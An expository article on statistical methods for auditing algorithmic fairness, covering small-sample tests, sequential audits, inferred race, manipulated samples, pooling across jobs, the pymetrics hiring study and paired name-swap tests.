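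The choice of statistical method matters much more for tiny groups. In Adult, a standard dataset for predicting who earns over $50,000 a year, one intersectional group had two people in the test data, both predicted to have low incomes. The Wald test puts their selection rate 19 to 20 points below everyone else's, which is far too narrow a range for two people. The error arises because the test measures variation as p(1 − p), where p is the group's selection rate, and this is zero when p is zero. The Bayesian interval runs from 19 points below to 49 points above, which better reflects the evidence, but it depends heavily on the starting assumption. When that assumption drew on the training data instead of treating all possibilities as equally plausible, the upper limit fell to between 0 and 4 points.

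No test can find discrimination in a group below a certain size. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a model rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before the result is significant. A model that rejected every group at the same 90% rate would still reject all 35 about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵ ≈ 0.025). If the model rejects half of all applicants, at least nine members of a group of ten must be rejected for the result to be significant.

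The researchers tested the procedure on Adult and COMPAS data, splitting each dataset at random 20 times and training a new model each time. They compared it with a simple rule that flags any gap over 10 points. For one small COMPAS group, the simple rule flagged a violation in about half the splits, while the procedure gave the same result in every split. The procedure also found significant gaps below 10 points in large groups. Across all Adult groups and splits, it reported 1,097 violations with the minimum count set at 30 and 1,159 with it set at 1, so most results didn't depend on using the Bayesian test for groups with moderately small counts.

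Size-adaptive testing addresses only part of the problem. It tests for exact parity, so a trivial gap in a huge group still counts as a violation, and it doesn't correct for the number of groups tested. The researchers also describe the four-fifths rule as limiting the gap to 20 percentage points, but the rule limits the ratio of selection rates.

### Sequential auditing

Obtaining each decision may take an auditor time or money, so it makes sense to stop once the answer is clear. But using an ordinary significance test to decide when to stop makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who checks five times as the data come in, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%. More checks raise that chance further. In experiments by Chugg and colleagues, repeated testing without a correction sometimes gave false alarm rates above 50%.

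Their alternative works like a series of bets. A skeptic starts with $1 and bets that the model favors men. For each pair of one man and one woman, she might stake 20% of her money. She wins that amount if the model recommends only the man, loses it if the model recommends only the woman, and otherwise keeps what she has. If the model is even-handed, she can't expect to make money, and the chance that she ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every pair and report a disparity if the skeptic reaches $20. If the model recommends 50% of men and 40% of women, this takes roughly 300 pairs on average. The actual method takes longer because it has to estimate the best stake from the results.

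*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents a sequential audit that can also conclude that a model complies. It is meant for outside auditors who can submit cases to a model but can't inspect its workings. In the basic version, they see only the model's yes-or-no decisions.

1. Set a tolerance, here a gap of 5 percentage points.
2. Submit a randomly chosen case and record the person's group and the decision.
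3. Find the pair of selection rates with a gap above 5 points that best fits the data so far, and the best-fitting pair with a gap of 5 points or less.
4. Calculate the logarithm of the first pair's likelihood divided by the second's.
5. Stop and report a violation if the result is 2.77 or more, or compliance if it is −1.56 or less. Otherwise, submit another case, up to a maximum of 4,000.

For the 1,000 job applicants, the figure is about 1.2, so the audit would continue. If the rates stayed at 50% and 40%, the figure would reach 2.77 after about 2,300 applicants. A test for exact parity needs far fewer applicants, because this audit has to show that the gap is more than 5 percentage points.

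The researchers ran each audit 20 times on models that predict income from census data, comparing men and women. These are some of the results when the auditor saw only decisions:

| Data and measure | True gap | Average cases used | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, selection rates | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| California, selection rates | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
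| Adult, true positive rates | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| California, true positive rates (first model) | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| California, true positive rates (second model) | 0.9 points | 1,257 | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The method saves a great deal of work when the gap is far above the tolerance, but is often inconclusive when the gap is close to it. The result in the last row is more worrying, because two of the 20 audits declared a violation even though the second California model had a gap of less than 1 point. The researchers derived their stopping limits from a classical test with nominal error rates of 5% and 20%, but they don't claim that the limits guarantee those rates here.

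Audits that used a fixed number of cases were correct at least 95% of the time. For true positive rates in the Adult data, comparing the sequential method with the fixed audit is unfair to the sequential method, because the fixed audit used all 3,362 available cases. The researchers calculated the true gap from those same cases, so the fixed audit couldn't get the answer wrong.

In California, access to the model's raw scores reduced the average number of cases for selection rate audits from 2,349 to 708, but it made audits of true positive rates less conclusive. An audit that uses raw scores also compares average scores instead of decisions, and two groups can have the same average score but different numbers of people above the cutoff. Pitsiorlas and colleagues therefore treat score-based audits as proxies for an audit of the decisions.

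A model may also change during or after the audit. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, note that a comprehensive audit can take several months and that an update can alter the property being audited. A sequential test can keep running after an update. In one experiment, Chugg and colleagues replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, and their test detected the change without exceeding its intended false alarm rate.

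## Missing group data and samples chosen by the audited company

Many companies don't have the group data that an impact ratio requires. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) describes two industries where data on race is scarce. The law generally bars American lenders from collecting it for credit cards, car loans or student loans, but they do collect it for mortgages. Health plans lack it for most members because it is expensive to gather and many people fear that revealing their race will lead to discrimination. In hiring, some applicants decline to state their race or sex. EU law lets some companies process such data specifically to detect bias.

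Even complete records are weak evidence if the company under audit decides which ones the auditor sees.

### Worst-case bounds

Suppose 100 more people apply for the job without stating their sex, and the model recommends 46 of them. If the auditor drops them, the women's impact ratio stays at 0.80. To see how wrong that could be, the auditor fills in the missing answers in the two most extreme ways:

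1. The ratio is lowest if the 46 recommended people are all men and the 54 rejected people are all women. The women's rate is then 160/454, or 35%, the men's is 346/646, or 54%, and the ratio is 0.66.
2. The ratio is highest if the 46 are all women and the 54 are all men. The rates are then 206/446 and 300/654, both about 46%, and the ratio is 1.01.

The true ratio for these 1,100 applicants must lie between 0.66 and 1.01, whatever people's reasons for not answering. Only 9% of the applicants have missing data, but the range runs from a clear failure of the four-fifths rule to parity. Unlike a confidence interval, the range won't shrink with more applicants if the same share of them don't answer.

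Outside information can narrow the range. If a share s of some set of people got a recommendation, and a share w of them are women, then the share who are women with a recommendation must lie between

max(0, s + w − 1) and min(s, w)

Statisticians call these the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Suppose the auditor learns that 40 of the 100 people are women. With s = 0.46 and w = 0.40, the model recommended somewhere between none and all 40 of them. First names give tighter bounds. Suppose 40 of the 100 people have names that are 90% female, so 36 of them are women, and the model recommended 16 of these 40. At least 12 of those 16 are women, because only four of the 40 are men. The other 60 people include four women, and the model recommended 30 of the 60.

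| What the auditor knows about the 100 people | Women recommended among them | Women's ratio, all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 46 | 0.66 to 1.01 |
| 40 are women | 0 to 40 | 0.69 to 0.98 |
| 36 women among 40 people, 4 among the other 60 | 12 to 20 | 0.77 to 0.83 |

Kallus and colleagues apply this method when the auditor doesn't know anyone's group. The auditor has one dataset with decisions, surnames and addresses, and another, such as the census, that links surnames and addresses to race. Kallus and colleagues prove that unless these proxies perfectly predict either people's race or the decisions, different disparities will fit both datasets equally well, however much data the auditor has. Any single estimate therefore depends on an extra assumption. In their mortgage example, which used location and income as proxies, the range of possible disparities was wide. The range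 was much narrower in a study of doses of the blood thinner warfarin, where genetic data predicted race well. An auditor can conclude that a disparity exists if the range excludes zero, even if the range is wide.

### Inferring race from a surname and an address

Regulators often want a single number anyway. The usual way to get one is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula, which is an application of Bayes' rule:

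P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to race r. P(g | r) is the share of people of race r who live in area g. The sum runs over all racial groups.

For example, an applicant might have a surname whose bearers are 40% Black and 60% white, ignoring other groups, and live in a neighborhood that is home to 6 of every 100,000 Black people in the country and 2 of every 100,000 white people. Multiplying gives 0.40 × 6 = 2.4 for Black and 0.60 × 2 = 1.2 for white, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 2.4/3.6, or 67%, compared with 40% based on the surname alone.

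The formula assumes that surname and location are unrelated among people of the same race. This assumption fails when relatives who share a surname live near each other. The formula can also misclassify women who take their husband's surname, because the name then reflects his race. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) predicts that the resulting bias will be greatest in groups whose women most often marry men of another race and take their names. An auditor comparing Black women with Black men could therefore find a gap that comes partly from the method.

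New York's rule for hiring audits avoids these errors by forbidding inferred data, as Cen and Alur note, so the comparison leaves out people whose race or sex is unknown.

### How errors in inferred race change the measured gap

An auditor can use the probabilities to assign each person to the most likely group, sometimes leaving out people whose probability for that group falls below a threshold. The auditor can instead count each person fractionally, so that someone with a 70% chance of belonging to group A and a 30% chance of belonging to group B counts as 0.7 of an A and 0.3 of a B.

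*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) uses small examples to show how far assignment can go wrong. A high-income area has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a low-income area has 30 from A and 70 from B. The auditor knows only where each loan applicant lives. The table gives the paper's two examples, a third that reverses the bank's treatment of neighbors, and the results of splitting.

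| Approval rates, high-income area (A, B) | Approval rates, low-income area (A, B) | True gap | Gap by assignment | Gap by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| 80%, 70% | 30%, 20% | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

Assignment puts everyone in the richer area into group A and everyone in the poorer area into group B, so it measures the gap between the areas. Splitting measures the gap between the groups correctly when the bank approves neighbors from A and B at the same rate. But when the bank approves members of A more often than their neighbors from B, splitting understates that gap, so it partly hides the kind of discrimination an auditor would most want to find.

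Chen and colleagues then tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which they knew the applicants' race. When they inferred race from location alone, assignment overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and splitting understated them. Raising the threshold for assignment from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and left 63% of applicants unclassified. Chen and colleagues warn that the smaller error at 50% was partly luck, because two opposite biases offset each other.

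High accuracy does not guarantee a good estimate either. *STRATA* (2025), which presents a rival method, puts BISG's overall accuracy in the low to mid 80 percent range. It also cites research on small-business loans in which errors in inferred race biased the measured approval gap by up to 43%. Xin and colleagues show how this can happen, using data on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same zip code, then inferred race from first name, surname and location. The inferred race was right for 81% of voters overall, but the method labeled about a third of Black voters as white.

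By self-reported race, premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters. About 22% of the people inferred to be Black were white, which pulled that group's average toward the white average and would on its own have reduced the gap to $1.71. But the gap by inferred race was $3.42, because location affects both the premium and the inferred race. The same method slightly understated the gap for Hispanic voters, at $3.32 instead of $3.55. After controlling for age, sex and local economic conditions, the gap for Black voters was still larger by inferred race ($2.27) than by self-reported race ($1.74).

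A larger sample won't remove these errors, because they come from how people are assigned to groups. Waiting for people to report their race may help, but it delays the audit. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) found that measured health disparities changed as late reports of patients' race came in. The size and direction of the error depended on the groups and the illness, and inferring race in the meantime didn't fully solve the problem.

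### What an audit with incomplete data should disclose

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, proposes nine disclosures for audits that recommend a way to make a model fairer. They fall into three groups:

- What the audit compared: every method it considered, the rule for choosing among them, and any methods that produced identical predictions.
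- How to judge the result: how much it changes when the auditor repeats the audit with complete data, how many records lack group data, and whether data is missing more often for some groups.
- Who bears the cost: the gaps between intersectional groups, accuracy for the worst-off group alongside overall accuracy, and which group is worst off, including how often that changes between runs.

A simulation with American census data supports repeating the audit. When Tomar hid some or all of the group labels, the recommended method changed 37% of the time. Rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed the recommendation 54% of the time, so the 37% is not clear evidence of damage from missing data. Hiding every label raised the rate of change to 60%, mainly because some methods then produced identical models and an alphabetical tie-breaker chose between them. Counting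 identical models once reduced that rate to 44%.

The simulation doesn't show that missing data is harmless, because it hid labels only from the methods for correcting the model. It kept everyone's true group for measuring the results, which a real auditor can't do. The reruns also used different samples of people, which exaggerates how much of the change was due to the seed.

For a hiring audit that reports only impact ratios, the most useful of the nine items are the number of people with missing data and the pattern of whose data is missing. New York already requires audits to report the number. To calculate worst-case bounds, a reader also needs to know how many of those people the model selected, which isn't among the nine.

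### When the company supplies the sample

Suppose the employer gives the auditor files for 60 of its 600 men and 40 of its 400 women. A typical random sample would include 30 recommended men and 16 recommended women, so the women's recommendation rate divided by the men's would be 0.80. If the employer instead picks the files so that 20 of the 40 women are recommended, the ratio rises to 1.00. The auditor can't prove from this result that the files were handpicked, since about 12% of honest random samples would include at least 20 recommended women. If the employer had to hand over half its files, it would need 100 recommended women among 200 to get the same ratio. Fewer than one in 10,000 honest samples would include that many.

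Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, study this problem on a larger scale. In their scenario, a company has a model with a low impact ratio and wants to submit a sample with a ratio of at least 0.8 that still resembles its full data. The auditor sees only the sample, but a supervisory authority can demand the full data and check whether the sample is representative. The authority draws many random samples of the same size from the full data and measures how much each one differs from it. If the company's sample differs more than nearly all of these, the authority treats it as manipulated.

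The researchers tried several ways of constructing misleading samples from seven datasets whose true ratios ranged from 0.30 to 0.69. For three of the datasets, they could construct a sample that reached 0.8 and passed all seven statistical tests. Two of the three started fairly close to 0.8. The third, on bank account fraud, started at 0.35, but only about 1% of its cases had a positive outcome, so changing a few records had a large effect on the ratio. On the Adult income data, where the true ratio was 0.30, the highest undetected ratio was 0.54 when the sample was a tenth of the data and 0.42 when it was a fifth.

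Lafargue and colleagues recommend that auditors choose the sample themselves where possible, demand large samples, and keep the right to see the full data or request more of it. They also advise combining several tests, because a sample designed to pass one often fails another. An authority that already has the full data can calculate the true ratio, but testing the sample can still show that the company misled the auditor, which the researchers treat as a separate breach.

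If auditors submit their own test cases to the model, the company can't choose the sample, but it may still control the answers. Volkswagen designed cars to detect emissions tests and temporarily comply with the limits. A company that can recognize an auditor's queries could likewise send them to a fairer model than the one it uses on applicants. Making test cases look like ordinary applications reduces this risk.

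### When the company changes the model afterward

An honest audit can also become out of date. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much worse a model can get after passing one. Their auditor checks the decisions on up to B people from a fixed pool. The company may then switch to any model that gives those people the same results. Even if the auditor chooses whom to check as well as possible, the company can widen the gap in selection rates by at least

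(N − B) / s_max

N is the number of decisions that the company could reverse to widen the gap, and s_max is the size of the larger group. If B is greater than N, the bound is zero.

In the original pool of 1,000 applicants, the company could widen the gap by recommending the 300 men it had rejected and rejecting the 160 women it had recommended, so N is 460. If the auditor checks 100 people, the gap can grow by at least (460 − 100)/600, or 60 percentage points. The auditor's best choice is to check 100 of the recommended women. The company can then recommend all 600 men and only those 100 women, which raises the gap by 65 points, from 10 to 75, and lowers the impact ratio to 0.25. To rule out any increase, the auditor would have to check all 460 people.

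However, a sample made up only of recommended women can't be used to estimate the original gap. Verma and colleagues prove that if the sample must also estimate that gap accurately, the auditor has fewer checks left for the decisions most open to change, so the company has more room to change them.

The theorem describes a company that can change any unchecked person's result without affecting anyone else's. Ordinary models are less flexible. When the researchers looked for the most biased logistic regression or neural network that still matched the audited decisions, the gap grew by less than the theoretical bound. On the COMPAS data, a logistic regression could change very little once more than about 50 people had been checked. In general, larger audits reduced the possible harm but didn't eliminate it.

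Companies also have ordinary reasons to update models, such as a change in the market. Ajarra and Basu study a cooperative version of the problem, in which the company tells the auditor what kinds of model it might switch to. The auditor estimates the gap in selection rates from a sample of the current model's decisions and looks for replacement models that would keep that gap the same. Finding one such model is "weak" auditing, and finding all of them is "strong" auditing.

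The number of decisions the auditor needs depends on how flexible the possible replacements are. The usual measure of flexibility, the VC dimension, is the largest number of cases that a class of models can label in every possible way. It overstates the difficulty here because many labelings treat the two groups alike. In one of the paper's examples, there are eight ways to accept or reject three people, but only five distinct patterns of treatment by group. Ajarra and Basu define a smaller measure, the SP dimension, that counts only these patterns. The required sample is at least proportional to

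SP dimension / ε²

where ε is the acceptable error, so halving the error requires about four times as many decisions. If the VC dimension is infinite, no finite sample is enough for either kind of auditing. This fits the result for a company that can switch to any model at all, and it suggests that an auditor should get the company to specify in advance which updates it may make.

In experiments, the researchers replaced a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 decisions, the estimated gap was off by about 2.3 percentage points on the COMPAS data and 0.8 points on data about students' grades. Elsewhere in the paper, they report errors below 0.5 points for the replacement models, so the method's exact accuracy is unclear.

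### What each level of access can establish

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Published figures | Whether the ratios follow from the reported counts, and whether chance could explain a gap | Whether the counts match the company's records |
| Raw decisions | Selection rates for any group or combination of groups, and how much data is missing | Whether the company left out records, and how the model would treat other people |
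| Query access | How the system responds to cases the auditor chooses, including copies that differ in one detail | Selection rates among real applicants, and whether applicants face the same model |
| The model itself | How this version treats any case, without the company seeing the tests | Whether the company actually uses this version |

Cen and Alur argue that query access should be the minimum an auditor gets. It lets the auditor see how a particular model behaves without exposing trade secrets, and use the same tests on models built in different ways. Access to the training data or procedure cannot replace it, because the same data and procedure can produce models that treat people differently. But the data and procedure can explain a disparity. For example, an auditor who saw how developers had trained the hospital algorithm would have learned at once that it predicted cost instead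 of illness.

They also claim that query results are certain to match the system's behavior in practice. That is true only if the company answers the auditor's queries with the model it uses on real people. An auditor with the raw applications and a copy of the model can check this by running the applications through the copy and comparing the results with the recorded decisions. If they don't match, the company may have given the auditor a different model, or it may have legitimately updated the model between the dates of the decisions and the copy, so the auditor also needs a dated record of each version.

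## Equal rates overall, unequal rates within each job

An auditor with complete and accurate records still has to choose which decisions to count together. Suppose an employer is filling two jobs, and 100 men and 100 women apply for each.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Less selected group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | Women | 0.50 |
| Second job | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | Men | 0.50 |
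| Both jobs together | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | Neither | 1.00 |

In each job, the ratio of selection rates is far below the four-fifths threshold, and each gap has a z of 4.3, so neither is likely to be due to chance. Men and women have equal selection rates when the two jobs are combined, but the women selected for the second job don't improve the chances of a woman who applied for the first.

Pooling can also produce a gap that doesn't exist in either job. If a larger share of women than men apply for the job that is harder to get, the women's overall selection rate will be lower even when each job selects both sexes at the same rate. Statisticians call this kind of effect Simpson's paradox. It also explains why the overall gap in the worked example disappeared among applicants with the same kind of work record.

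The unit of analysis is the set of decisions over which an auditor calculates a rate. The federal guidelines treat each job separately, which leaves less data for each comparison. Many jobs will never attract the 385 people per group that an auditor needs to reliably detect a gap between rates of 50% and 40%. The choice of unit matters most for software vendors, whose models may screen applicants for hundreds of different jobs.

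### One vendor, 1,746 positions

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company pymetrics scored all of the applications and provided the data voluntarily. It could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but couldn't veto their findings.

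Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. To build a model for a job, pymetrics had at least 50 of the employer's current workers in that role play the games. It then trained the model to distinguish these workers from other players, whose profiles it drew at random from its own database. The training data included no one labeled as having done the job badly.

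Each model scored applicants from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5, who made up 58% of a position's applicants on average. The researchers couldn't see what employers did next, so they assumed the other applicants were rejected. This assumption is reasonable given that the average position drew 2,404 applications.

They counted a position as having adverse impact on a racial group if it met three conditions:

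- The group's impact ratio was below 0.8.
- The z statistic for the gap was at least 1.96.
- The result remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for testing many positions.

They tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

### What the pooled figures hid

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to them |
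|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

In the pooled data, every group is well above 0.8. Position by position, about one model in ten had adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received 39,986 of their applications. (News summaries from Stanford University (2026) and others describe the 26% as a share of Black applicants. It is a share of applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position was 31%.)

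If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of the 39,986 applications from Black applicants would have gone forward. That is an average gap of 29 percentage points, compared with 6 points between Black and white applicants in the pooled data. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 of 115,317 applications, or 25 points.

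Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, explains the difference with an imaginary tool that favors Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out. The real data look less symmetrical, because Black applicants also fared worse in the pooled figures and only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants. Pooling mostly averaged some very large gaps with many small ones.

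Grouping similar jobs together hid disparities within individual jobs almost as much as combining all jobs did. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group examined with an average ratio below 0.8 (0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants), and it contained very few positions. In computer and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, but one in six positions had adverse impact on them.

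The 10.6% figure depends partly on how much data each position had, and flagged positions averaged about 490 Black applications. Without the correction for multiple tests, the share rises to 17.6%, although more of those results would be false alarms.

Missing data is a bigger problem. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, and fewer than half of the 1,746 positions had enough data to test for adverse impact on Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total adverse impact, because they couldn't count affected people who didn't report their race or test positions with too few reports. This is plausible for the total number of people affected, but in any single position, including the people who didn't report their race could raise or lower the ratio.

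The four-fifths rule may also not apply to some of these jobs, because only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, 54% gave no country, and the most common city was London. The researchers also had no measure of job validity, meaning whether the models picked people who would do the work well. Their results therefore identify positions where an American employer would have to justify its screening, but can't show whether the employer would be able to justify it.

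The study doesn't establish Stanford HAI's further claim that the tools "increase racial bias", because it has no data on how the same employers would have chosen without pymetrics.

Nobody has shown what caused the gaps. The models never received applicants' names or résumés, so any proxies must have been in how applicants played the games. Bana offered this as her guess in *Q&A* (Smith, 2026). One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and she pointed out that caution means something different to someone living near the poverty line. She also suspected that the employees used as positive examples weren't very diverse.

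### Why earlier checks found no problem

The company's own researchers had already published an analysis of 60 models, which had screened about 400,000 candidates for 26 employers in 2019 and 2020. They calculated an impact ratio for each model, and the ratios averaged 0.93 for Black candidates compared with white candidates and 0.97 for Hispanic candidates. They concluded that building models to limit disparate impact works.

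An average of ratios can hide models with low ratios, just as a pooled ratio can. The standard deviation of the Black–white ratios was 0.10, so if they followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would have been below 0.8. Some of those low ratios could have been due to chance, but the estimate is close to what Bommasani and colleagues later found. The two analyses may therefore differ more in which number they report than in what they found about the models.

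The company had also paid for an outside audit. In the summer of 2020, a team from Northeastern University examined its source code, documentation and sample data. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a paper that four pymetrics employees co-wrote, describe the test that each model had to pass before release:

1. A data scientist ran the model on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who had reported their race and sex, with equal proportions from each group.
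2. The model passed if the lowest group's selection rate was at least 0.8 times the highest group's, with the cutoff at both the 50th and 70th percentiles.
3. If no version of the model passed, pymetrics didn't release one.

Wilson, Mislove and colleagues audited the code and confirmed that it did this. They also tried to get a biased model through by feeding it doctored data, and failed. In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, they concluded that the company "passed this audit". To help protect their independence, pymetrics paid the whole grant in advance, and the auditors kept the right to publish whatever they found.

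The audit covered only testing before release, so its conclusion is compatible with the later findings. A model can have a ratio above 0.8 among past players and below 0.8 among applicants for a particular job, because Black and white applicants for that job may differ more in how they play than Black and white players in the database do. The company said it kept testing models on real applicants after release, which would have shown such gaps, but the auditors didn't check that claim. They also didn't examine whether the games measured anything relevant to job performance.

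Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment on the 2026 study, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The closest thing to a reply is the New York audit of Harver's own tests, mentioned earlier, which dates from July 2025 and covers applicants from 2024. *Understanding Your Assessment*, pymetrics' customer guide to the results, reports that Black applicants had the highest selection rate of the main racial groups, at 59%, and that the lowest ratio was 0.91, for Asian applicants.

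This could mean the models have improved since 2022, when the researchers' data end. But the audit pools every job, as New York's guidance appears to allow, and leaves out the 67% of applicants whose race was unknown, so a customer can't tell from it whether the model for any particular job has a ratio above 0.8.

### Rejection by every employer

When many employers use one vendor, they may also keep rejecting the same people. Bommasani and colleagues call this reliance on the same vendor algorithmic monoculture. They use the term systemic rejection for cases where an applicant is not recommended for any position they apply to. Systemic rejection can happen to people of any race, so an audit of selection rates by group won't detect it.

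The simplest cause is a shared model. The researchers found 42 models that served more than one company, and an applicant assessed twice by the same model would get the same score both times, but this happened to few applicants. More often, different models scored the same performance, because pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days. If two models gave similar weight to quick reactions, a slow player would score poorly on both.

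Some people will be rejected everywhere by bad luck, so the researchers compared the actual rate with what independent decisions would produce. If an applicant applies to k positions with recommendation rates s₁ to sₖ, the chance of rejection from all of them is

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

If rejections were independent and each had the average probability of 41.8%, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four (0.418⁴). Among the 35,712 people who did apply to four, 10% were. The researchers' baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate, and systemic rejection, meaning rejection from every position a person applied to, exceeded that baseline for every number of applications they examined. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4% of them, or about 20 people, were rejected every time. In the data, 84% of people applied only once.

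But independence is a strict standard, because two employers that judge applicants well will tend to reject the same weak candidates even if their methods are entirely separate. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of how good the applicants were, so for comparison they turned to an earlier experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. They treated résumés with the same name and personal traits as one applicant. Of the applicants with four applications, 29% were rejected every time, compared with the 33% expected if decisions were independent. Across all numbers of applications, the results were statistically indistinguishable from independent decisions.

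They suggest that the excess rejection in their own data may therefore be specific to having one vendor. The experiment is weak support for this, because Kline and colleagues designed the résumés to be equally appealing. The companies had no weak candidates to agree about, so their decisions would have looked nearly independent even if they were good at spotting such candidates. The comparison can't separate the effect of a shared vendor from the effect of real differences between applicants.

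A simulation gives better evidence about whether the rejected applicants were unsuited to work. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through its other models, which produced usable results for 939 people and 495 models. Each person got a recommendation from at least 52 models. People who had been rejected everywhere they applied therefore matched the profile of some employer they hadn't applied to.

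Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers then limited each person to models that had also screened people who applied to the same positions. Under this more realistic limit, applicants would need 25 applications to reduce the chance of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent. Even then, a recommendation would only put them in the pool a human recruiter considers.

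## Paired tests that change only the applicant's apparent group

A paired test can show that two equal applicants received different treatment. A gap in selection rates doesn't show this, even if it is large and within a single job, because the people being compared differ in more than their group. In a paired test, the auditor submits two versions of one application that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a first name, a pronoun or a stated trait. If the version from "Emily" gets an interview and the version from "Lakisha" doesn't, nothing in the résumé except the name can explain the difference.

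A single pair proves little, because the result could be a quirk of that résumé or that name. The auditor therefore submits many pairs and counts the ones that get different answers. Suppose that only the white-named copy succeeds in b pairs and only the Black-named copy in c pairs, out of n pairs in all. Then

gap in selection rates = (b − c)/n

McNemar's test checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain:

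χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) submitted 24,024 pairs to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The model called back only the white-named copy in 953 pairs and only the Black-named copy in 443, so the gap is 2.1 percentage points and χ² is about 186. The other 94% of pairs got the same answer for both copies and don't affect χ². Because so few pairs got different answers, pairing makes the estimate of the gap more precise. If the model had called back half the applicants, comparing two unrelated groups of the same size would have given a standard error about three times as large.

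### Equal treatment without equal rates, and the reverse

A paired test checks for disparate treatment. It can't find a disparity that comes from a neutral criterion, because both copies of an application meet the criterion or neither does. Two models for the 1,000 applicants in the worked example show the difference between these two sources of disparity.

| Model | Men recommended | Women recommended | Impact ratio | Files whose result depends on the applicant's sex |
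|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for everyone, which favors unbroken work records | 300 of 600 | 160 of 400 | 0.80 | 0 |
| The same scores, with a lower cutoff for women than for men | 276 of 600 | 184 of 400 | 1.00 | At least 48 |

The first model fails demographic parity but passes a paired test, because changing the name from Mary to Mark leaves the career break in the file and the recommendation stays the same. The second model meets parity but fails the paired test. It rejects 24 men it would have recommended if they had appeared to be women, and it recommends 24 women it would have rejected if they had appeared to be men.

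The result also depends on which signal of group membership the test changes. Swapping only first names would not have revealed that Amazon's abandoned hiring tool penalized the word "women's", because a phrase such as "women's chess club captain" would have stayed on both copies of the résumé.

### Tests of human employers

Economists developed these tests to study people. Early versions sent pairs of actors to job interviews, but the actors in a pair were never identical, and they knew the study's purpose. Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), avoided both problems by sending nearly 5,000 invented résumés, with names assigned at random, in response to more than 1,300 job ads in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with white-sounding names got one callback for about every 10 résumés, and those with Black-sounding names got one for about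 every 15. A white-sounding name raised callbacks as much as eight additional years of experience. A stronger résumé raised callbacks by nearly 30% for applicants with white-sounding names and by less for those with Black-sounding names.

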